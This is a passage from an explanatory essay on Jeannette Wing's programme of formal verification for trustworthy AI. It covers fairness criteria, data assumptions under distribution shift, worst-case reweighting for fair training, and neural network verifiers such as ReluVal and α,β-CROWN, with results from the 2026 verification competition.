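But the verifier can't determine which demand the court should drop. It also can't determine whether the records fairly represent who committed crimes, since police may have watched one group more closely. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) argues that checks on a single model cannot show whether unfairness was already present in the process that generated the data. A result on one set of records also may not hold for another. Mandal and colleagues describe a classifier whose gap in acceptance rates was at most 0.02 on its training data but at least 0.2 when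 they gave the same records different weights.

### Who chooses the definition

One objection to Wing's whole approach is that choosing between these criteria is a political decision about who should bear the harm from mistakes, and a proof may make it look technical. Wing cites a tutorial by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan whose title, *21 Definitions of Fairness and Their Politics*, suggests the same. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" and argues that a score can meet a formal criterion and still do unequal harm, depending on how people use it. A high-risk score brings a stricter sentence in some places and help with staying out of trouble in others, so the consequences of a wrong label are quite different.

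Wing replies, only in the 2021 version, that law, policy and social norms can supply the setting for a formal question. This works well when an institution has already made the choice. Chouldechova mentions that law or regulation may require employers to hire equal proportions of different groups. If so, legislators have chosen demographic parity, and a verifier can check a recruiting tool against it, as Microsoft checked compliance with its privacy policy.

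It works less well for risk scores. Pennsylvania and Virginia allowed courts to use them in sentencing as long as the sentence stayed within accepted guidelines, but that kind of rule doesn't settle whether to use ProPublica's criterion or Northpointe's. If nobody else decides, whoever writes P has to. Official statements of principle may not help much either. In *Never trust, always verify*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) collected 100 reports on trustworthy AI from governments, companies and other organisations, and concluded that differing interpretations of the principles could bias how people put them into practice. Their keywords include human dignity, solidarity and democracy, which are even harder to express as a formula than fairness.

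So Wing accepts most of the objection in her reply. Someone has to make a political choice before the proof can begin. Formalization still helps at that stage, because people have to state the choice precisely enough for others to dispute it. Without the formula, ProPublica and Northpointe could have kept citing accurate figures at each other indefinitely.

Precise statements also matter because people use the same terms to mean different things. Wing's 2019 slides call Northpointe's criterion "statistical parity", but Chouldechova uses that name for labelling equal proportions of each group high risk. A contract that required "statistical parity" without a formula could mean either. *Executive Briefing* (Hines, 2019), a talk by a Capital One researcher who also spoke at the symposium, described definitions of explainability as varying by field, model, use case and researcher.

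### Properties of language models

The definitions above suit systems that choose from a short list of answers, such as "stop sign" or "high risk". Language models produce free text, which makes several of the properties harder to define.

In a keynote in October 2024, Wing showed examples of language models inventing things. One had cited references that do not exist. Another had reported a patient's body mass index, although the medical record gave a height but no weight. She listed the same properties as in 2021, and attendees' notes on her 2025 lecture contain nearly the same list. Invented facts presumably fall under reliability or accuracy, but neither heading is a formal definition.

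A narrow rule, such as requiring every reference in the output to appear in a particular library catalogue, is easy to state, and a simple program can check it. Verifying that a text contains no false statements is harder because it would require a formal account of what any sentence claims and a complete record of the relevant facts. Researchers have no agreed definition that supplies these.

Robustness is harder to define for text than for images because it depends on a measure of how similar two inputs are. A small change in pixels is at least a rough guide to what people would consider the same picture, but there is no equally good measure for sentences. Adding the word "not" to a question barely changes the text but can reverse the right answer, while a paraphrase may change every word and leave the answer as it was.

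Error rate balance needs a yes-or-no prediction and an outcome to compare it with. Most people would call it unfair if a language model wrote warmer letters of recommendation for men than for women, but the letters contain neither a yes-or-no prediction nor an outcome. Someone could count words of praise and compare the totals, though people could easily disagree about which words to count.

Differential privacy carries over best, because it concerns the training program rather than the text, but its formula depends on what counts as one person's record. That is usually clear in a hospital database, but in a collection of emails and web pages, facts about one person may be scattered through documents that many other people wrote. Protecting each document would not necessarily protect the person.

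### Proof beside other methods

Wing calls her list of properties "unwieldy". She hopes researchers will find what the properties have in common and express them in a single logic, as they did for concurrent programs when they sorted requirements into safety and liveness. Her 2019 slides include an encouraging example of such a connection: PixelDP, a method by several of her Columbia colleagues that adds random noise inside an image classifier. It uses the mathematics of differential privacy, treating small changes to an image somewhat like changes to one person's record, to turn a privacy guarantee into a robustness guarantee. How a shared logic would help with accountability is less clear, because responsibility for an outcome involves people and institutions as well as M.

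Wing said in 2020 that formal methods were only one way to increase trust in AI, and in 2021 she named others: testing, simulation, monitoring a system while it runs, threat modelling, vulnerability analysis, and reviews of code and data. The symposium's participants had also called for ways to audit AI systems and for more work on ethics and law. Technology companies were already giving developers tools to measure fairness, including IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn.

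Some of these methods can find errors that no written property covers. DeepXplore, a 2017 testing tool that Wing also described in her slides, gives the same input to several neural networks and alters it until their outputs differ. At least one network must then be wrong, so the tool doesn't need a definition of a road or a safe turn. In one example, a driving network handled a road scene correctly but would have caused an accident when the tool darkened the picture. Wing reports that DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks. It can't show that no errors remain, and it will miss any mistake that all the networks share.

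## 2020 to 2021: putting assumptions about data into the proof

A precise definition of fairness gives a verifier something to prove, but a model that treats one set of applicants fairly may be unfair to the next. In both versions of "Trustworthy AI", Wing therefore proposed that people who verify a machine-learned model should write down what they assume about the data and make it part of the theorem:

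D, M ⊨ P

M is now the trained model, without the car or recruiting system around it. P is a property such as "the approval rates of any two groups differ by at most 0.05". D describes both the data people train M on and the data they will use it on. The formula means that M has property P as long as the data fit D. If they don't, the proof guarantees nothing about M, just as the proof about the bank program no longer applied once someone had installed the nightly audit.

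D plays the role that E, the environment, plays for an ordinary program, but it is harder to write because it has to cover data nobody can see yet, such as next year's job applications. Someone who verifies a device driver can consult the operating system's documentation and often its code.

Wing sees two differences between this task and ordinary verification. One is that M and P both involve probability. The bank program either can deadlock or it can't, but a recruiting tool is fair to a degree, which might be measured as the difference between two approval rates. To prove a bound on that difference, a verifier has to calculate with probabilities and real numbers. Wing suggests starting from the logics that engineers use for computer-controlled machines. Some of these can express statements such as "the brakes respond within a tenth of a second with probability at least 0.999". Hybrid logics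 combine quantities that change smoothly, such as a room's temperature, with quantities that jump, such as a heater's on/off setting.

Training also involves chance. The weights start at random, so the same training program can produce two different models from the same data, and a proof about one does not cover the other. A company that retrains its model every month would need either a new proof each time or a proof about the training program, like those for differential privacy.

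The other difference is the role of data, which Wing thinks is perhaps the more significant of the two.

### Available and unseen data

Wing divides data into available data, which people already have and use to train and test M, and unseen data, which M will process later. A machine-learned model is meant to do well on unseen data, but all the evidence about how it will do comes from available data. Most of what she writes about D is questions about how to reason from available data to unseen data.

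Some of the questions concern the data at hand. Engineers usually train a model on one part of the data and test it on the rest, and Wing asks what a given split guarantees about a property such as accuracy or fairness. Suppose a company has 2,000 old applications, 5 per cent of them from a small minority, and sets aside a random fifth for testing. The 400 test records are enough to estimate the model's overall accuracy to within a few percentage points, but only about 20 of them come from the minority. If the model's true approval rate for that group is 50 per cent, the measured rate will be off by more than 11 points in roughly one test out of three. The company might therefore want a different split for fairness than for accuracy, a possibility Wing also raises.

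She also asks how much data is enough. In deep learning, more data generally makes a model more accurate, but it may not make the model fairer or more robust. More records would reduce the sampling error for the small minority, but they wouldn't correct the bias if past interviewers had undervalued its members. A model trained on ten times as many of the interviewers' decisions would learn the same preference more precisely. The company would need a new kind of data, such as how well people did in the job, and even that would be missing for everyone the interviewers had turned down.

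Unseen data are harder to handle because there is nothing to count. Wing suggests describing them by a data distribution, or by a stochastic process, which is a rule that generates inputs with some randomness. The mean and variance completely describe a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution. For more complicated cases, she suggests probabilistic programming languages such as Stan, in which people write statistical models as programs.

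She then asks what to do about large datasets that fit no common model, which is the usual situation. One dataset that Mandal and colleagues used describes each of 1,994 communities by 123 features. Even if every feature were a yes or no, there would be about 10³⁷ possible combinations, and a complete description would need a probability for each. Any D that a person can write down must leave out most of this detail.

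### Which distributions the theorem should cover

In ordinary verification, P is a statement about all cases, such as "for all whole numbers x, the program returns a positive number" or "for all sequences of steps, the program never deadlocks". Wing asks what "all" should refer to when M is a machine-learned model.

Requiring a property to hold "for all inputs" makes sense for robustness around a single photograph, where the inputs are slightly altered versions of it, but not for an approval rate, which is defined only for a population. The requirement is also too strict for accuracy. No vision system labels every possible picture correctly, and most possible pictures are noise that no camera will ever record.

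Wing's alternative is to make P a statement about distributions, but "for all distributions" is also too demanding. People build a model for distributions that occur in the real world, and some possible distributions are absurd. For example, every applicant from group A could be excellent and every applicant from group B hopeless. A recruiting tool could then approve both groups equally often only by ignoring how good the applicants were.

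A verifier therefore has to specify a class of distributions, a set that includes the populations M might plausibly meet and leaves out the rest. The theorem then has this form:

for every distribution Q in the class D, M has property P on data from Q

Wing wants a recruiting tool to be fair to any future population of applicants that is "similar", under some formal definition, to the one in the training data. A small example shows how much this guarantee depends on the definition.

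### When the applicants change

Suppose a classifier approves 80 per cent of experienced applicants and 20 per cent of inexperienced ones in group A. In group B, it approves 60 per cent and 40 per cent. If a proportion s of each group is experienced, the approval rates are

group A: 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s

group B: 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

| Experienced applicants in each group | Approved in group A | Approved in group B |
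|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 44% |
| 40% | 44% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% | 52% |
| 80% | 68% | 56% |

When half of each group is experienced, the classifier satisfies demographic parity exactly. If a large employer nearby closes and its staff start applying, the proportion might rise to 80 per cent. Group A would then be 12 points ahead, even though the model is unchanged and treats each kind of applicant as it did before.

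The gap between the two rates is 0.4 × |s − 0.5|, so a verifier can prove that it is at most 0.04 if s is between 0.4 and 0.6. That is a complete instance of D, M ⊨ P. Besides the range of s, D includes the assumption that the proportion of experienced applicants is the same in both groups. If that proportion can be 60 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B, the gap can reach 0.08. D also includes the assumption that M keeps approving 80 per cent of experienced applicants in group A, which could fail if the newcomers are older and M also uses age.

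An engineer might retrain the model so that it approves 80 per cent of experienced and 20 per cent of inexperienced applicants in both groups. The gap is zero when the same proportion of each group is experienced. But if 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B are experienced, the gap is 0.12, which is larger than the original model's 0.08. Which model is fairer therefore depends on which changes in the population are allowed for.

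Wing asks what would count as a counterexample for a machine-learned model. Here it is a whole population, such as one in which 80 per cent of applicants are experienced. She also asks what engineers should do when they find one: fix the model, amend the property, or collect new data and retrain. The repair was obvious for the bank program but isn't here, because a change that helps with one population can make things worse for another.

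### Training against the worst weighting

Wing also raises the possibility of making P a constraint during training, so that it holds for a whole class of distributions when the model is in use. Engineers might then avoid checking the finished model. Mandal, Wing and colleagues had tried this for fairness, and Wing cites that work in the 2021 version of her article.

Their class of distributions consists of reweighted versions of the training data. Normally each of the n records has a weight of 1/n. A reweighting gives record i a weight wᵢ instead, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. If half the applicants in the example above are experienced, multiplying their weights by 1.6 and everyone else's by 0.4 produces the population in which 80 per cent are experienced.

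Let W be the set of all such weightings. The loss of a classifier h under the weighting w is

loss(h, w) = Σ wᵢ · ℓ(h(xᵢ, aᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ stands for a person's features, aᵢ for their group and yᵢ for the true outcome, and ℓ measures the error on one record. Let gap(h, w) be the largest difference between the weighted approval rates of any two groups. The team wanted to solve

min over h of [max over w in W of loss(h, w)], where gap(h, w) ≤ ε for every w in W

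Among the classifiers whose gap never exceeds ε, this picks the one that does best under the weighting that is worst for it.

The algorithm is a game between a learner and an adversary:

1. The learner proposes a classifier.
2. The adversary finds the weighting and the two groups for which the gap is largest.
3. If that gap is larger than ε, the adversary adds a penalty for it to the learner's loss.
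4. The learner trains a new classifier that takes all the penalties so far into account.

This game is nested inside another, in which the adversary moves weight towards the records that the learner gets wrong, so the learner has to be fair and also accurate under unfavourable weightings. The final classifier chooses at random among the classifiers from all the rounds.

Once the adversary fixes the total weight of each group, finding the worst weighting is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The adversary therefore tries a grid of group totals and solves one linear program for each total and pair of groups. This avoids checking every possible weighting, which would be impractical because their number grows exponentially with the number of records, even after rounding. The learner's step amounts to ordinary training in which some mistakes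 are penalised more than others. This is NP-hard in general, so the team used logistic regression, a simple and fast method, as an approximation.

The team proved two guarantees. After T rounds of the outer game, the worst-case loss is at most √(2/T) + α above the best achievable, where α is the error left over from the inner game. With 200 rounds, the first term is 0.1. After a number of rounds proportional to n/ε², the inner game gives a classifier whose gap is at most 2ε under every weighting in W and whose loss is within a multiple of ε of the best. As stated, the theorem bounds this loss relative to every available classifier, but the proof supports the bound only relative to classifiers that meet the fairness constraint.

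W is so large that very few useful classifiers meet the constraint for demographic parity. One weighting in W puts all of group A's weight on a single approved applicant and all of group B's on a single rejected one, which makes the gap 1. To keep the gap small under every weighting, a classifier has to give everyone in the training data nearly the same chance of approval. Wing's own objection to "for all distributions" therefore applies to the theorem.

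In their experiments, the researchers tested the classifiers on a much smaller class. They kept each group's share fixed and let each weight vary only between (1 − c)/n and (1 + c)/n, where c sets how far the data may change. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Outcome to predict | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,020 | earns over $50,000 a year | men and women |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | high rate of violent crime | majority-white and other communities |
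| Law School | 1,823 | passes the bar exam | white and non-white students |
| COMPAS | 2,000 | reoffends | black and white defendants |

They compared their classifier with ordinary logistic regression and with three existing fairness methods, which respectively adjust the training data, the training procedure and the finished model's decisions. They randomly split each dataset five times, using 64 per cent of the records for training, 16 per cent for choosing settings and 20 per cent for testing. As c increased, their classifier's unfairness grew more slowly than the others' on most datasets, for both demographic parity and error rate balance. This came with a drop in accuracy of at most 5 to 10 per cent on the ordinary test data. Without reweighting, the methods were about equally fair except on COMPAS, where they differed by up to 12 per cent.

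Even the smaller class includes some strange populations. Suppose a classifier approves half of each group and c is 0.2. The worst weighting counts approved members of group A and rejected members of group B 20 per cent more, and everyone else 20 per cent less. The approval rates become 60 per cent for group A and 40 per cent for group B, a gap of 0.2. If the same factor applied only to experience in the applicant example, the gap would be 0.04. A classifier can reduce the larger gap by approving hardly anyone, approving almost everyone, or leaving more decisions to chance. This probably explains part of the loss of accuracy.

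The experiments do not demonstrate the theorem's guarantee either. The proof uses 36n/ε² rounds of the inner game, which is about 4.6 million for 1,280 training records and an ε of 0.1. The team ran five rounds for demographic parity and ten for error rate balance. The results are evidence that training against bad weightings helps on four small datasets, but the tested classifiers had no proof of fairness.

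### Other kinds of change

A reweighting can make some past applicants more common, but it can't add a kind of applicant who never applied. Mandal and colleagues suggested looking next at broader classes, such as all distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the training data. This distance is roughly the average change in people's features needed to turn one population into the other. If inexperienced applicants have one year of experience and experienced ones have six, going from 50 to 80 per cent experienced means adding five years to 30 per cent of applicants, an average of 1.5 years per person.

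Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, worked out how to bound a classifier's unfairness over every distribution within a chosen distance of the observed data. They first showed that measured fairness can vary widely even when the population stays the same, by drawing 10,000 samples of 1,000 records from standard datasets and recalculating the classifiers' fairness on each.

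Users of their method must choose how far from the data the guarantee should reach. The influx of experienced applicants described above would be covered at a distance of two years but not one. Statistical theory can help choose a distance large enough to cover sampling error, but a sample can't show how much the population will change later. Ehyaei and colleagues also assume that the proportions of groups and outcomes stay exactly the same, so their guarantee would not cover a rise in the number of qualified applicants in one group.

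Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, studied precisely this kind of change. One of their examples is a hospital that trains a model to predict a disease, which then becomes more common in one group of patients but not in another. They assume that sick patients in each group go on having the same symptoms as before, and so do healthy ones. If π is the proportion of a group that has the disease, the proportion the model flags is

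π × (true positive rate) + (1 − π) × (false positive rate)

This is the formula from the applicant example, with "sick" in place of "experienced". The two error rates stay the same when π changes, so a model that satisfies error rate balance (which they call equalized odds) continues to satisfy it. A model that satisfies demographic parity usually stops satisfying it. They proved that a model that does better than guessing in both groups can satisfy demographic parity before and after such a change only if the proportions in the two groups change in one particular ratio. With the numbers from the applicant example, group B's proportion would have to change three times as much as group A's. If 60 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B were experienced, for instance, the classifier would approve 56 per cent of both.

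The choice of P therefore affects how much D has to cover. Someone who expects the disease to spread unevenly needs to predict its future frequency to guarantee demographic parity, but not to guarantee error rate balance.

Asiaee and Aryan also offer a repair for people who need demographic parity. It estimates the new proportions from unlabelled data about the new population and adjusts the model's thresholds. In one test on the Adult data, it reduced the gap from 0.189 to 0.013, while accuracy fell from 84.6 to 82.1 per cent. The researchers created the change by resampling in a way that satisfied their assumption, so the test doesn't measure how often real changes satisfy it. The repair also needs data from the new population, so it can restore fairness only after the change has begun.

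Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, allow only the relative sizes of the groups to change. If a model approves 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another, its overall approval rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent as the second group's share of the population grows from zero to 100 per cent. The overall rate stays constant exactly when the two groups' rates are equal, so demographic parity is equivalent to stability under this kind of change. Their guarantees hold for any mixture of groups, even if it is not known in advance. They argue that robust methods for broader classes of change can give guarantees too loose to be useful, as happens with the set of all weightings. But their class excludes the applicant example, where the change is within the groups.

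| Work | What may change | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | how common each past record is | the records themselves |
| Ehyaei and colleagues | people's features, within a chosen distance | the proportions of groups and outcomes |
| Asiaee and Aryan | how common the outcome is in each group | the features of people with a given outcome in each group |
| Taturyan and colleagues | the relative sizes of the groups | the mix of people within each group |

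*Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, lists other kinds of change and discusses why a model may fail to adapt to each. Researchers have made progress on Wing's question of how to specify a class of distributions, since every entry in the table is a precise answer, but much less on how a company should decide which class its future applicants will belong to.

### Why trust D?

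Wing raises an objection to her own proposal. The assumptions people make about unseen data may be the same ones they relied on to build M. Suppose a company trains a model on past applications because it expects future applicants to be similar, and then writes this expectation down as D. If the expectation is wrong, M and D are wrong in the same way, and a proof connecting them will not reveal the error. Wing calls this a "seemingly logical deadlock" and compares it to ordinary verification, in which people also have to assume that E and P are correct and may need to revise them later.

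She offers two solutions. One is to check D separately, using statisticians' tools for criticising models. For example, one could generate artificial data from D and compare it with real data. If half of all applicants are experienced under D, a random sample of 100 new applicants should contain between 40 and 60 experienced people about 95 per cent of the time. A sample with 80 would be strong evidence against D.

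D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero (2022), in *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system*, built this kind of check into a formal logic. Its rules let a person derive that a process is trustworthy if the frequency of a result over a given number of trials is close enough to the intended probability. For example, 30 heads in 100 coin tosses are compatible with an intended probability of 35 per cent but not with a fair coin. D'Asaro and colleagues cite Wing's article and show that a statistical check can be a step in a formal derivation.

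Passing such a check is weaker evidence than failing it. A sample with 55 experienced applicants out of 100 fits the assumption that half are experienced, but it fits 60 per cent just as well. Checks on single features can also miss changes in how the features combine. In the example from Mandal and colleagues where new weights made a nearly fair classifier unfair, the distribution of each feature looked almost the same as before. Someone comparing the old and new data one feature at a time would probably have accepted D.

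Wing also suggests starting with a D small or simple enough for a person to check by inspection, then refining it step by step. She expects that people may have to change M and P along the way too. In the applicant example, the first D might be that half of each group is experienced. When the proportion reaches 80 per cent, the company could widen D and accept a larger gap, or retrain the model to treat experience the same way in both groups. If the proportion then rises in only one group, the company has to revise D again.

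This process differs from SLAM, the driver checker whose method inspired it, in two ways. SLAM's simplified program could do everything the real driver could do and more, so if the checker found no violation in it, the driver had none either. A small, simple D leaves out populations that may occur, and a proof based on it does not cover them. To copy SLAM, a verifier would have to start with far too many distributions and rule out the impossible ones. SLAM could also test each suspicious path against the driver's actual code, but when an adversary produces a population in which the model is unfair, the verifier has no comparable way to check whether that population will ever exist.

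Both suggestions are therefore limited by the available data. A statistical check and a decision about whether a counterexample is realistic both require a sample from the population in question. If future data differ from everything on record, D may pass every check and still fail later. Attendees' notes on Wing's 2025 lecture still list how to specify unseen data among the open questions. The 2024 proposal she co-wrote has the same problem on a larger scale, because it depends on a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the world.

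A company can still use D as a condition for running the model. If the proof holds for populations in which 40 to 60 per cent of applicants are experienced, the company can check the percentage every month and stop using the model when it leaves that range. This protects applicants only against changes that somebody thought to measure, and the company will already have used the model to assess that month's applicants. It can review those decisions later, but there may be no chance to correct a self-driving car's mistake on a kind of road that nobody described in D.

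## 2017 to 2026: what has been proved about neural networks

Once people have written down P and D, a verifier must show that M satisfies P. In her 2021 article, Wing could point to only a handful of tools that did this for machine-learned models. Each handled one kind of property, and she thought it was still a challenge to scale them to industrial systems. Today's verifiers can prove narrow properties of an image classifier with more than a hundred million parameters. Published results for transformers, the kind of network behind language models, mostly concern very small examples. No verifier can prove that a vision system recognises pedestrians, because nobody can state that property exactly.

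### Bounding a network's output

Take a network with one input x, somewhere between −1 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the property P is that y never exceeds 1.5. Testing can't prove this, because x can take infinitely many values. Interval analysis covers all of them at once by passing ranges through the network instead of single values. If x is in [−1, 1], then h₁ and h₂ are both in [0, 1], so y is in [0, 2]. This doesn't settle whether P holds, because the upper limit is above 1.5.

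In fact y never exceeds 1. The calculation gives 2 because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, as though both could be 1 at once. But h₁ is 1 only if x is 1, and h₂ is 1 only if x is −1. This is known as the dependency problem, and one remedy is to split the input range and repeat the calculation on each part:

| x | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0 | [0, 1] |

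The two rows cover every possible x, so y is at most 1 and the property holds. Interval analysis may fail to prove some true properties, but if the arithmetic is right it can't prove a false one, because each range includes every value the unit can take.

### Advice for aircraft

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) explains that the system uses 45 small neural networks to approximate a large lookup table, which saves memory and time. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has six layers of 50 units, with about 13,000 parameters, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

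In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with Reluplex, an SMT solver adapted to units that output either their input or zero. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) replaced the solver with interval analysis. Suman Jana, one of the developers of the paper's tool, ReluVal, which came from Columbia, later worked with Wing on fairness under reweighting.

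ReluVal reduces the dependency problem by keeping formulas for as long as it can. In the team's example, a small network computes a steering angle from a distance x between 4 and 6 and an approach angle y between 1 and 5. One hidden unit computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Plain intervals give [11, 27] for the first unit and [5, 11] for the second, so the output could be anything from 0 to 22, which is too wide to prove that the steering angle is at most 20. If the tool subtracts the formulas first, it gets x + 2y, which is between 6 and 16. When a unit's input might be positive or negative, ReluVal can no longer keep the formula, so it switches to numeric intervals and splits the input range if the result is too loose.

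| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | unfinished after 5 days | 4 hours |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 34 | 34 hours | 33 hours |
| If the intruder is near and comes from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | 6.4 hours | 3.6 minutes |
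| If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | 61 hours | 47 seconds |

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was 200 times as fast as Reluplex on average, but the speedup ranged from almost nothing to more than 24,000 times.

ReluVal could also show where a property fails. One network was supposed to advise "strong right" at any distance between 400 and 10,000 feet, with the angles and speeds fixed. The tool split the range into about 262,000 pieces and found that the network complies up to 6,402 feet but not always beyond. ReluVal also found a counterexample to each of 40 false properties. A leading method of searching for counterexamples found one for only 24 of them, even when the team started it from 50 different inputs, so an engineer who relied on that search might have believed the other 16 properties were true.

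The same team's *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a successor, Neurify, which encloses each uncertain unit between two straight lines. In the small network above, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so y ≤ 1 follows without any splitting. Neurify proved the "strong right" property in 21 seconds and was on average 20 times as fast as ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks.

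Image networks were much harder to verify. Wang and colleagues tried ReluVal on a network that reads handwritten digits, with 784 inputs (one per pixel) and two layers of 512 units. They proved that 956 of 1,000 test images were safe if each pixel could change by one brightness level, and 721 if it could change by two. At five levels, they could prove almost none safe. Halving the range of every input gives 32 pieces for ACAS Xu but about 10²³⁶ for the digit reader. ACAS Xu was also easier to specify, because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, which people can use to say what an aircraft should do.

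### Fairness and privacy

FairSquare, a tool from 2017 that Wing cites, uses probabilistic verification to check whether a model is fair. The user supplies the model and a second program that generates the population, so FairSquare was proving statements of the form D, M ⊨ P four years before Wing's 2021 article. To find how likely the model is to approve a member of each group, FairSquare fills the set of approved people with boxes whose probabilities are easy to calculate. If the model uses many features, the set has many dimensions and an irregular shape, and the tool may need a very large number of boxes.

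LightDP, from the same year, checks whether a program is differentially private. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients with a disease plus random noise, and each extra unit of noise is less likely by a factor of e^ε. If the true count is 40, the hospital publishes 43 when the noise is 3. If one more patient has the disease, it publishes 43 when the noise is 2. The extra patient therefore changes the probability of publishing 43 by a factor of e^ε, which is the most the definition allows. LightDP turns the random program into an ordinary one that adds up the exponents of such factors as it runs, and a verifier can check that the total never exceeds ε. For an AI system, the random program would be the training program.

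### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, the developers of neural network verifiers have compared their tools in an annual competition. The organisers run all the tools on machines of equal cost and set a time limit for each case. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The latest round had 13 tools and 3,618 cases (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Eight teams took part the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

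The winner was α,β-CROWN, whose current team is at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It decided 94 per cent of the 3,373 cases in the main track. Like Neurify, it encloses units between straight lines, but it also adjusts the lines to suit the property. Suppose the small network's output were h₁ − h₂ instead of h₁ + h₂. This is always equal to x, so it is at most 1. To prove that, the tool needs an upper line for h₁, such as (x + 1)/2, and a lower line for h₂. Any line −sx with a slope s between 0 and 1 will do for h₂, and the resulting bound is

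h₁ − h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2 + sx ≤ 1 + s

The bound is 2 when s = 1 and 1 when s = 0, and the bound of 1 is exact. The α in the tool's name refers to slopes like s. A large network has one such slope for every uncertain unit, and the tool improves them all together by gradient steps, much as training improves weights.

If the bound is still too loose, α,β-CROWN picks an uncertain unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is positive and one where it is negative. It bounds each case separately, drops those where the property holds and splits the rest again. The β refers to extra terms that add these sign conditions to the calculation. Splitting units instead of inputs avoids the problem ReluVal had with 784 pixels, although a network with 300 uncertain units could still have 2³⁰⁰ cases. The tool can finish only because good bounds eliminate most of them early. It also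 runs on graphics processors, which can work on many cases at once.

These are some of its results:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, a photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Road sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
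| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition. The 18 properties require the network to give the same answer for a given photograph after bounded changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. Each proof covers only one photograph and slightly changed versions of it, so the network's size is a poor guide to how much of its behaviour the proofs cover.

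The road signs are closest to Wing's opening example, the stop sign with graffiti. The networks are unusual in that most of their weights can only be 1 or −1, and the best network labels 96 per cent of German road signs correctly. For each of nine images, the verifiers had to show that the label stays the same if every pixel changes by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels. No verifier proved any of these 45 properties.

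Nearly half of the cases in the main track were fairly easy. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately minimal tool that searches briefly for a counterexample, bounds the network once and then stops. It settled 46 per cent of the cases. Other benchmarks contain only cases that simple methods can't prove, so the percentages in the table don't show how often a verifier would succeed on a typical photograph.

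Still, progress on older problems has been considerable. PyRAT, a French tool that came third, took about one or two seconds for each of the first 28 ACAS Xu cases in the results, though on much better hardware than ReluVal had. Vibecheck came second. Its developers, Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe, had the AI coding assistant Claude Code write it over two months. It decided only 56 fewer cases than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

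Verifiers can also handle some of the meaningful changes that Wing wanted to cover, such as rotating an image. One way is to feed the classifier from a second network, which turns a few numbers into a distorted picture. With a network that slants handwritten digits, the best tools proved 64 of the 72 cases and disproved the rest. Another benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises an object in a room when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements are of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

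### Transformers and language

Transformers are harder to verify than older networks. Their attention mechanism multiplies numbers that all depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products less closely than they approximate max(0, x). The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and label only about 60 per cent of their test images correctly. Their designers had to make them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component, so that verifiers might succeed. The property to be verified was that changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range does not alter the answer.

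The sentence classifiers come from a benchmark that avoids verifying a language model. One detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, a question some chatbots must by law answer truthfully. For each such question, the benchmark takes many rewordings, uses an existing language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, and draws the smallest box that contains these lists. The verifier's task is to prove that a small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The other classifier, for medical questions, is tested the same way.

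The best tools settled all 1,080 cases, but 61 per cent of the properties turned out to be false. The importance of these failures is unclear, because a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs cover only points inside the box, and a user may phrase the question in a way that nobody generated, which the language model may place outside it. The proofs also don't cover the language model itself, although it is part of the system.

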